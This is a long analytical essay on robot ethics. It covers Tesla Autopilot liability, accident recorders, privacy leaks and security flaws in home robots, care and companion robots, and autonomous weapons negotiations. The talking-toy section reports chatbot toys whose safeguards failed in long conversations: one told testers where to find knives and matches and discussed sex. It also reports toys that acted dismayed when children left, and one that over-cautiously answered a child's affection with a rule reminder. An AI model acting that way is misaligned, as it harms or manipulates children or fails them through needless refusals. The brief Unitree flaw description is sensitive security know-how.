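American law has developed largely through lawsuits, and the most important recent one concerns Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is supposed to watch the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The crash killed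 Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee was plainly careless, but the jurors still held Tesla partly responsible, which is evidence that blame does not always fall on the nearest human.

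The punitive damages also affect Tesla's incentives. The jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. With compensation alone, Tesla would have paid only a third of that amount, like the maker that leaves out the sensor, but with the punitive damages it would pay nearly twice that amount. Such awards may encourage companies to fix dangerous designs, but they could also discourage them from selling systems that prevent more crashes than they cause.

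The trial judge refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. They argued that excessive awards hold back useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. A bill in the Florida Senate to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

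Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. One involved a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A settlement like this may compensate the family fairly, but it can leave open what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call accountability gaps, because the public never gets an account of what went wrong.

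### The ethical black box

All of these ways of assigning responsibility require someone to find out what happened. Winfield and Jirotka suggest that driverless cars, for example, should have a public body like the one that investigates plane crashes. They stress that people must see its investigations as impartial and thorough.

To give such investigators data, Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed, the relevant parts of its internal state and what it did. The name is slightly misleading, since the recorder would make no ethical judgments.

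Suppose a care robot's arm hits a man in the face. If the robot's log has a clear camera image of him but doesn't list him among the detected objects, investigators should look at the vision software and how the company trained it. If he is listed, they should look at the software that planned the movement. If that software sent a stop command and the arm kept moving, the brakes or motors probably failed. The log may also show that a remote operator had taken control. Each finding points to different people, who could all plausibly blame one another without the log.

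Accurate records can also show that the operator was at fault. In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This would be hard to establish reliably without a record of how far the pedal was pressed.

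A recorder has limits, especially for robots with learned controllers. It may show that the vision software missed the man without showing why. Investigators would also need the exact version of the software that was running, so they could replay the recorded images through it and see what changes the result. Even a complete record of events doesn't establish whether the company's testing was good enough.

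The recorder is also of little use if the manufacturer controls who sees the data. In the Florida case, Tesla said for years that it didn't have important data from the crash. The Washington Post reported that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer, and that Tesla afterward found a copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy and had not hidden the data. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified event records for systems of several autonomous machines, so that an auditor could work out what caused a bad outcome. Certification would make a record harder to dispute, but someone other than the manufacturer also needs a legal right to read it.

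Regulators should require the recorder before deployment, because nobody can recover what a robot's sensors registered if the robot didn't save it.

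## How urgent are privacy and emotional dependence in homes and care?

A robot that keeps a log for accident investigators may also keep pictures of whoever was in the room. The loss of privacy is minor enough to accept in a factory, but it is more serious in a home, where people may be half dressed and some may be guests who never agreed to be recorded.

### What a moving camera adds

Residents can learn to stay out of a wall-mounted security camera's view, but a robot vacuum goes under the bed and into the bathroom, and a humanoid can open a drawer. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, warned in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that a cleaning robot's cameras could record receipts and bills.

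The owner of a home robot can consent to this, but a babysitter or a visiting neighbor usually has no chance to. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends notices at the entrances to places where robots operate, with a contact for questions. Notices could work in a café, but few people will put up a sign for dinner guests, and a guest who objects can do little except leave.

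A robot can also intrude without recording anything. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Robots and Privacy* (2010) that people react to humanlike machines as if somebody were there, so a robot in the house can take away the feeling of being alone. People can get that feeling back by sending the robot to another room, but not by encrypting its data. The harm is hard to assess because people may get used to the robot, and it isn't clear whether someone who no longer notices it has regained her solitude or just stopped expecting it.

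### The pictures from iRobot's test vacuums

The best-documented leak began in 2020, when iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, was collecting images to train its software. Employees and paid volunteers tested development versions of the Roomba J7 (Pringle, 2023), and the robots photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, whose contract workers label data, and workers in Venezuela shared some of the images in private Facebook and Discord groups. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 screenshots and first reported the leak in December 2022.

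These were test machines, so the leak doesn't show that ordinary Roombas were sending out pictures of their owners. Each test vacuum had a green sticker saying it was recording video, and iRobot told testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the rooms where it ran. But HotHardware pointed out that iRobot wouldn't share the agreements, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the testers knew strangers would look at the images. iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the company responsible for the leak.

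The labelers were supposed to see the pictures, so nobody had to break into anything. A person has to mark which shapes are chairs before the software can learn to recognize one. Any company that trains robots on video from homes and pays people to label it takes the same risk.

### Remote operators in the home

Today's home humanoids let people see inside the house both while the robot works and afterward. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began offering humanoid cleaners in the summer of 2026 in a pilot open to 1,000 households. Its technicians wear virtual-reality goggles to view the house through the robot's cameras, and they direct most of what it does, including where it vacuums.

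The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reviewed Tau's terms of service. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole visit, and Tau uses the footage to train its AI. The company doesn't blur faces, and it keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Its license to use the footage is perpetual, even if the customer closes the account. Tau also says it can't remove what a model has already learned from footage that is later deleted.

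Tau sets some limits. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and its microphones are off. The company promises not to use facial recognition or sell the data. It shows the live feed only at operator stations in its own building, but staff can reach saved video from elsewhere. Its outside labeling company can view footage but not download it, though a worker could still photograph the screen.

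Tau has told its customers plainly that the service's price depends on recording. Someone who reads the terms can make an informed choice for herself, but not for her roommate. Tau requires one adult to be home during the visit, and that adult can stop it at any time.

So far this affects few people. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a reporter's test for MIT Technology Review, said in November that Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings. Its chief executive told CBS News that he wants to reach 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027. At an hour each, that would produce about 52,000 hours of video from inside homes every year. He expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, but the recording would continue if Tau still wanted footage for training.

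1X sells its humanoid robot, NEO, to households for $20,000. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. A 1X employee needs access to its body and cameras for complicated chores. The owner decides in an app when an operator may take control and for which tasks. According to The Jerusalem Post, owners can also mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people so the operator can't see them. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, conceded that some risk of a security breach always remains.

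NEO's blurring, if it works, protects guests better than Tau's terms do. Blurring software has to detect a person before it can hide them, and it is most likely to miss someone in an unusual position, such as lying on the floor behind a sofa. It also doesn't hide private items such as a letter on the table.

### Security flaws in robots already on sale

Outsiders have also gained access to consumer robots. In February 2026 The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal, who had been trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, found that he could reach about 7,000 of the vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video and see floor plans. Encrypting the connection didn't prevent this, because DJI's server accepted the login for his own vacuum without checking that he was asking only for that vacuum's data. DJI said it had fixed the problem.

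A flaw in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree was worse, because it gave an intruder control of the machine. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it in September 2025. Owners of Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids use Bluetooth to connect them to Wi-Fi, and every robot used the same encryption keys for that step. The keys had leaked online, so anyone within Bluetooth range could pose as the owner. The robot also inserted the Wi-Fi network name into a system command without checking it, so an intruder could enter a command in place of the name and the robot would run it with full privileges. An infected robot could then infect others nearby.

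Software engineers have known for decades how to avoid these elementary mistakes, so regulation would address them better than new ethical research would. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities, but most of its obligations apply only from December 2027, by which time households will have bought tens of millions more robots.

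### Cameras that never form a picture

Companies often promise to process images inside the robot and delete them. Doing so protects owners from leaks by labelers, but an intruder with full control of the robot, as in the Unitree case, can copy each image before the software deletes it.

Taras, Sünderhauf, Corke and Dansereau (2024) proposed a stricter remedy in *Inherently privacy-preserving vision for trustworthy autonomous systems*. They would use the lens and analog circuits to scramble and discard most of the visual information before the robot digitizes it, so that even an attacker with complete remote access would find no picture to steal.

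Suppose, for example, that a robot's camera has 640 × 480 pixels and so measures 307,200 brightness values. Fixed circuits add these up in 200 different weighted combinations, and the robot's computer receives only the 200 totals. The robot can still find its way around by storing the totals for each place it visits and recognizing the place when it later gets a similar list. But an intruder who wants the picture has only 200 equations for 307,200 unknowns, and an enormous number of different images would fit them.

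Software that has learned what bedrooms look like might still make a fair guess at the picture, because real rooms aren't random images. The weights also have to be built into the hardware, since an intruder who could change them and take enough readings of a still room could work out the picture. Taras and colleagues tested four designs on the task of locating the robot, all in simulation.

The method suits a vacuum, which mostly needs to know where it is and what is in its way, but not a robot that has to read the label on a pill bottle. A remote operator couldn't use it either. Companies like Tau also have a commercial reason to reject it, since the footage is part of what they want from each visit. Before choosing sensors, the maker of a simple robot should still have to explain why the robot needs an ordinary camera.

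### Would care robots leave people lonelier?

In care, a gain in privacy can come with a loss of company. Some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them in the toilet, but for others the stranger is the only person they will talk to that day. Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006) made the second point central to *In the Hands of Machines?*, which argues against robots in the care of frail old people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

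1. The social life of frail old people deserves protection, because human contact matters greatly to their welfare.
2. Many of them have very little contact, and much of it comes from staff who are there to wash, feed or lift them.
3. Care providers are short of money, so they will use robots to save on staff and not to give staff more time to talk.
4. Robots can't replace the lost contact, because they don't care about anyone.
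5. Introducing robots will therefore probably reduce contact that is already minimal, which the Sparrows call "indefensible".

On this argument even a floor-cleaning robot can do harm, if the cleaner used to stop and chat.

The third step is a prediction about employers, and the evidence on it is mixed. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used a survey of 860 Japanese nursing homes and found that homes with robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts. This counts against the idea that robots simply replace staff. But the study did not measure how much staff talked with residents, and Japan has a shortage of care workers and subsidizes the robots. Homes in a country with plenty of cheap labor and no subsidies might behave differently.

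In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes watching staff at a Japanese care home try out three robots. The robots made more work for the staff, who had to move, clean and store them, explain them to residents and monitor their use. If that is typical, robots may reduce human contact by taking up staff time, even when nobody loses a job.

Tony Prescott, a roboticist, replied to arguments like the Sparrows' by pointing to telepresence robots, which a ban on care robots would take away. These are usually a screen and a camera on wheels that someone steers from a distance. A daughter in another city can use one to follow her father into the kitchen and talk while he makes tea. A woman who can't leave home can use one to go around a museum with a group or look at shops with her friends.

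Prescott's reply shows that robots can increase contact, but the daughter may still visit less often because calling is so easy. Telepresence also raises the privacy problem again, since she could drive the robot into the bedroom while her father is getting dressed. He should be able to refuse a call, and the robot should not move until he answers.

Tamburrini (2015), in *On the ethical framing of research programs in robotics*, noted that the Sparrows and Prescott both hold that the social life of old people ought to be respected. He argued that this requires both protecting and promoting it. He based this on autonomy. To act autonomously, people have to understand their own reasons for acting, and they develop and keep this ability by dealing with other people. Anyone who values autonomy therefore has a reason to value social life.

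He then turned to fundamental rights. The EU's Charter recognizes the right of elderly people to take part in social and cultural life, and the right of people with disabilities to take part in the life of the community. From the duty to protect, Tamburrini concluded that researchers should not, as a short-term goal, build robots that meet a need for company by pretending to understand or to have feelings. From the duty to promote, he concluded that they should develop telepresence. He added a medical reason, citing research in which old people with more social ties lost their memory more slowly. (That research was observational, so part of the explanation may be that people see less of their friends once their memory starts to fail.)

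This is a good answer to whether care robots should be banned, since it judges each robot by its effect on someone's social life. It is weaker as law. Tamburrini describes these rights as legally binding, but the official explanations of the Charter list both articles as examples of "principles", which courts can use mainly to interpret laws that implement them. A resident whose care home replaces half its night staff with robots probably couldn't win a case on the Charter alone. Rights also don't settle how much contact is enough, which requires measuring how much contact residents have before and after the robots arrive.

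### Trials of companion robots

PARO is a robotic baby seal with white fur that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes or speaks to it. Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, a cluster-randomized trial with 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned whole homes rather than individual residents to each treatment, which kept residents in the comparison groups from borrowing a neighbor's seal.

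In nine homes, 138 residents each had the robotic seal PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off. The other 137 residents, in nine homes, had their usual care. Observers rated videos of the residents. Residents with the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the switched-off seal did. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who had usual care. But the working seal was no better than the switched-off one at improving mood or reducing agitation, and the three groups didn't differ on a standard agitation questionnaire.

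This trial is useful because it included a switched-off seal, which helps show what the robotics add. The usual worry about PARO is that it deceives people with dementia, who may believe it is alive. If the seal calms them about as well when switched off, the robotics mainly add engagement, which may not justify much deception. Engagement still has some value for a person who would otherwise spend the afternoon with nothing to do.

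Later reviews have done little to clarify whether these robots help. Abbott and colleagues (2019), in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents in care homes?*, reviewed 19 studies. Residents and staff said that robotic pets helped with loneliness and depression, but the pooled trials showed no statistically significant effect on either. In those trials, PARO modestly reduced agitation, by about a third of a standard deviation. In the same year, Pu and colleagues pooled nine studies of social robots for older adults and found no significant effect on agitation, anxiety or quality of life. The reviews included different robots and trials, and an effect that depends on such choices is probably small.

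A smaller trial does suggest an effect on loneliness. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, Robinson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care home to PARO sessions or ordinary activities. After 12 weeks, the PARO group had become less lonely relative to the others. The sessions took place in groups, so some of the benefit may have come from being with other people.

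Studies with weaker designs report much larger benefits. New York State's Office for the Aging gave hundreds of older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion that moves its head, and announced in 2023 that the device had reduced loneliness by 95 percent. That figure came from users' own reports, without a control group, and people who like a device are more likely to keep it and answer questions about it.

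None of these trials tests the Sparrows' prediction. Each trial added the robot to normal care, whereas the Sparrows feared that it would replace people. Ten or 12 weeks is also too short to find out whether residents become dependent. Wright describes one resident who grew so attached to PARO that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Researchers who report average mood could easily count her as a success.

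### Children, robot nannies and talking toys

Noel and Amanda Sharkey (2010) warned in *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* that long hours with a robot could damage small children's development. They drew on attachment theory, an account of how babies bond with their caregivers. A baby smiles, an adult smiles back, and from thousands of such exchanges the baby learns that someone will respond. Much of this happens during dull jobs like changing diapers, so the Sharkeys thought robots shouldn't take over even cleaning babies. They also opposed letting robots restrain children or spend unlimited time with them.

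The roboticists David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić answered that research was moving away from robots as sole caregivers. They also argued that leaving a child with a robot for long periods would be neglect, just as leaving her in front of a television would be. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a robot can turn to the child and use her name. As Tamburrini notes, the robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz found that people form deep emotional bonds with robots that can't return them, so a parent may more easily mistake a robot for adequate company.

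An experiment to test the Sharkeys' worst case would be unethical because it would mean depriving babies of care. The evidence on neglect comes from children whom adults failed to look after, and nobody knows how much of it applies to a child who has attentive parents and spends an hour a day with a robot. Some robots may even help children. Scassellati and colleagues (2018) put a robot designed to direct children toward people in the homes of 12 children with autism for a month. Each child used it for half an hour a day with a parent or other caregiver. The children got better at sharing attention with adults, even when the robot wasn't there, though the study had no control group.

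Toys that hold conversations using a language model have reached children sooner than robot nannies. Most only talk, so they are not robots, but some, such as the wheeled Miko 3, also move. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. A teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in detail. The safeguards tended to fail in longer conversations, which a child attached to a toy is likely to have. Some toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to go. Kumma's maker, FoloToy, withdrew the bear and soon put it back on sale, saying it had carried out a safety review.

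A toy can also fail a child by being too cautious. In 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported on 14 children aged three to five who played with Gabbo, a soft talking toy. When one child told Gabbo he loved it, the toy reminded him to follow the guidelines. The study is too small to show how such toys affect development, but this exchange suggests that filtering out bad words is not enough.

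The toys have data problems too. In January 2026 two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read about 50,000 conversations between children and toys made by Bondu. The company fixed the problem quickly. In September 2025 American authorities took action against Apitor, which makes programmable robots for children, alleging that its app let a Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent.

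A child who is attached to a robot can lose it suddenly when the company that makes it fails. Embodied, which made an $800 robot called Moxie for children aged about five to ten, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie relied on the company's servers for conversation, so parents had to tell their children that it would soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners run the robot without those servers. Regulators could require makers to have a plan for keeping robots working after a shutdown before they sell the first one, when the plan is much cheaper to prepare.

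The rules protect children's data better than they address children's emotional attachment to toys. Since April 2026, companies have had to follow American regulations that require separate parental consent before they share a child's data for purposes the service doesn't require, and that forbid them from keeping the data indefinitely. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will require manufacturers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health, but it doesn't apply until August 2030. In California, state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots.

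### How the two problems rank

Privacy and dependence often appear together on lists of soft or social harms, but they do well on different criteria.

| Criterion | Loss of privacy | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Leaks and break-ins have already happened | Attachment is already common, but its lasting effects are unknown |
| Social pervasiveness | Tens of millions of new consumer robots a year, though many have no camera | Far fewer companion robots, plus talking toys |
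| Severity | Usually moderate, sometimes grave | Probably mild for most people, possibly serious for small children and isolated adults |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can recall a leaked picture | Adults can often rebuild contact, but children can't repeat their early years |
| Vulnerability | Guests and children can't consent | People with dementia and small children can't consent |
| Neglectedness | Existing privacy law and security research cover much of it | Few studies last longer than three months |

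The vacuums and toys already in people's homes make privacy a widespread problem, so the case for addressing it doesn't depend on humanoids. Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90 percent of them in industry, which leaves about 1,500 for all other uses worldwide. San Mateo County supervisor Ray Mueller has proposed permits for humanoids so that officials can track where companies deploy them, according to KQED. This would help, but a registry that excludes vacuums would miss most of the cameras on home robots.

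Dependence is much harder to count, partly because it develops slowly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether companion robots reduce family visits to care homes by 10 percent. In this invented example, residents get an average of 4 visits a month, with a standard deviation of 3, so the researcher is looking for a drop of 0.4. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

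n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 0.4² ≈ 882

residents. If she randomizes whole homes with 15 participants each, she needs still more, because residents of the same home tend to be alike. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, to about 1,500 per group. That is 3,000 people in all, seven times as many as in the Queensland trial, and she would have to follow them for a year or more. Nobody is likely to notice a drop of this size by chance, though across a million residents it would mean 400,000 fewer visits a month.

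For a company building a strong robot, preventing serious injury should come before privacy and emotional dependence. A machine that might drop a patient isn't ready for a care home, however well it protects her data. But most robot vacuums and toys can't do much physical harm, and their makers should probably put privacy first, because sensors are hard to replace later and the remedies for the worst privacy flaws are well known.

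A research funder has more reason to choose emotional dependence, because little is known about it and companies have no commercial interest in finding out whether their customers see less of their families. It would be a mistake to wait for that research before protecting small children and people with dementia, since some precautions are cheap. Companies can design toys that don't act sad when a child puts them away. A care home that buys robots can record how many minutes a day each resident spends with another person, and a regulator can require the home to hire staff if the number falls.

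## Do autonomous weapons deserve first place?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. The most obvious reason to put them first is that they kill people when they work properly, whereas a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian has malfunctioned, and a companion robot that leaves its owner lonelier has failed at its job. Autonomous weapons are also developing fast, and deciding whom they may attack is a hard moral question even if they never make a technical error.

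Asaro gave the last two reasons in 2006. Unlike his morally simple automated car, a robot soldier in a city would have to tell civilians from enemies and follow rules of engagement without a human soldier's background knowledge or moral sense. He therefore considered autonomous weapons the most demanding case for robot ethics. But a demanding case may not be urgent, since philosophers can learn a lot from one that hardly ever occurs. The argument for first place depends heavily on how fast the weapons are arriving.

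### Weapons in use

Asaro expected armies to want robots most for fighting in cities, where streets and buildings suit people better than tanks or planes. Most of the change since then has been in the air. Some autonomous weapons had existed for years when he wrote. Phalanx guns on warships have been able to fire at incoming missiles automatically since about 1980, and Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Both attack equipment, usually with few civilians nearby.

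There is less evidence of autonomous attacks on people. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had pursued retreating fighters with weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone acting alone had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. In Ukraine, some small drones steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that this self-steering raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A person still picks the target, so these are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, but the higher hit rate shows why armies want more autonomy.

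According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones that can strike independently have been used in a few instances, but not widely. The activists want a treaty and would gain from describing the weapons as common, so their acknowledgment that use is limited is fairly credible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, described autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Its definition also covers weapons that attack only objects. In a longer paper, the ICRC (2026) warned of a trend toward looser limits on where militaries may use such weapons and against what targets. Asaro seems to have predicted the direction of change correctly but expected it to happen faster.

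### Who could answer for the killing?

Robert Sparrow, who had co-written the argument against care robots, published the best-known objection to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war is just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and considered three candidates for blame:

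- **The programmers.** If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less they control what it does.
- **The commanding officer.** She sent the aircraft into battle but didn't choose this target, so it would be unfair to blame her for the choice.
- **The aircraft.** It can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

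Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commanding officer. If she knows that the aircraft may bomb people who are surrendering and launches it anyway, people can blame her for taking that risk, just as they can blame an officer who fires inaccurate rockets at a town. If the aircraft is predictable enough for her to reasonably rely on it, she controls it much as she controls other weapons. The argument therefore counts most against unpredictable weapons, and much less against a gun that shoots down missiles.

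The responsibility gap, if there is one, is worse in war than in civilian life, where victims can often get compensation without proving blame. If a foreign army bombs a family's house, the family can rarely sue, because courts generally refuse to hear such claims against foreign states.

Asaro noted that militaries were trying to keep responsible people involved in deciding what to fire at. This helps only if those people have time to think. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a program called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account. Lavender is software, not a robot, but an officer approving a drone's targets at that speed would be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for choices she hardly made.

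### Dignity and the threshold for war

The argument from dignity applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that people should not leave the decision to kill a human being to a machine. The ICRC (2022) likewise objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". A soldier can decide to spare an enemy. A weapon that matches shapes to a target profile would have attacked the man George Orwell spared while fighting in Spain. Orwell held his fire because the man was running past holding up his trousers and no longer seemed like an enemy.

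But an artillery crew firing at a grid reference doesn't see the people it kills either. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that someone at least considered that particular attack, but an officer who decides to launch an autonomous weapon may have considered that decision just as carefully. Amanda Sharkey argued in 2019 that campaigners shouldn't rely on dignity alone, partly because the term is so unclear. The argument also doesn't apply to weapons that attack only missiles or radars, so it supports banning only some autonomous weapons.

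A third argument is that leaders will start wars more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, includes "lowering the threshold" for conflicts among the risks. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones also keep a country's soldiers out of danger, so this worry isn't specific to autonomy. But autonomy adds scale, because an army no longer needs a pilot for every drone. It may also add speed, if two sides' machines respond to each other before anyone can stop them.

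### Arkin's case for lawful machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He cited a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq in which about a tenth reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Fear, anger and the wish to avenge a friend contribute to war crimes. A robot has none of these feelings and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car holds a bomb or a family, but an army can let the car reach a robot and risk only the robot. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks.

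Arkin compared robots with actual soldiers and didn't claim robots would be perfect. This is a fair standard, but part of the robots' advantage comes from distance rather than autonomy. A person steering the checkpoint robot from a bunker could also wait safely, though she might still be tired or angry. Arkin's reasons also apply mainly to crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative. If a government orders an attack on civilians, an obedient machine might make the crime easier, unless its designers have built in a refusal that the government can't remove.

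The ICRC doubts that the benefits would appear, pointing out that civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. This is a good reply to the view that better technology automatically makes war more humane, but it doesn't test Arkin's claim, because people controlled most of the weapons in those wars. The ICRC raises a more direct objection in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), where it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Besides civilians, the law also protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, and a machine would have to recognize them.

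Telling fighters from civilians is difficult partly because fighters may be rare among the people a robot sees. Suppose a robot in a city sees 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It identifies 99 fighters but also mistakes 99 of the 9,900 civilians for fighters, so half the people on its target list are civilians.

Researchers could test Arkin's claim by giving soldiers and machines the same staged encounters, with people who surrender, carry tools that look like rifles, or help the wounded. They would count failures to stop real attackers as well as wrongful attacks, because a machine that never fired would make no wrongful attacks. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 2 of every 1,000 encounters and machines in 1, the researchers would need about 23,500 encounters for each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.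 However, soldiers in a staged test aren't afraid of dying, so the test would miss the wrongful attacks caused by fear, which Arkin expects robots to avoid.

The other evidence would have to come from complete combat logs that independent investigators could compare with what happened. Armies have obvious reasons not to release them. A good record in one war also may not predict how the machine will perform in the next, because enemies adapt. For example, they may pretend to surrender once they learn that the machine does not fire on people with raised hands.

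Even if robots reduced civilian deaths in each war, they might make wars more likely to start. If they cut civilian deaths per war by 30 percent but made wars 50 percent more common, total civilian deaths would rise by 5 percent.

### Negotiations in late 2026

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 the members told a group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW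 GGE* (2026).

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit what other autonomous weapons may attack, where, and for how long. It supported the experts' July draft, which would have prohibited using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. But the draft didn't ban targeting people, and the experts had dropped a rule confining the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show why that rule matters, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. A weapon that still has the bus listed as a target the next morning may kill ordinary passengers.

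On September 5, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that at the treaty's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, and nearly 100 countries backed a legally binding outcome. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), delegates on the last night were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three in the morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the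 conference ended with two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. In August, he and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric had warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

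The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has repeatedly voted for action. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, and some of the states that matter most have not supported them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Russia among that year's opponents, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine among the abstainers. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a related resolution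 on military AI, according to UN records.
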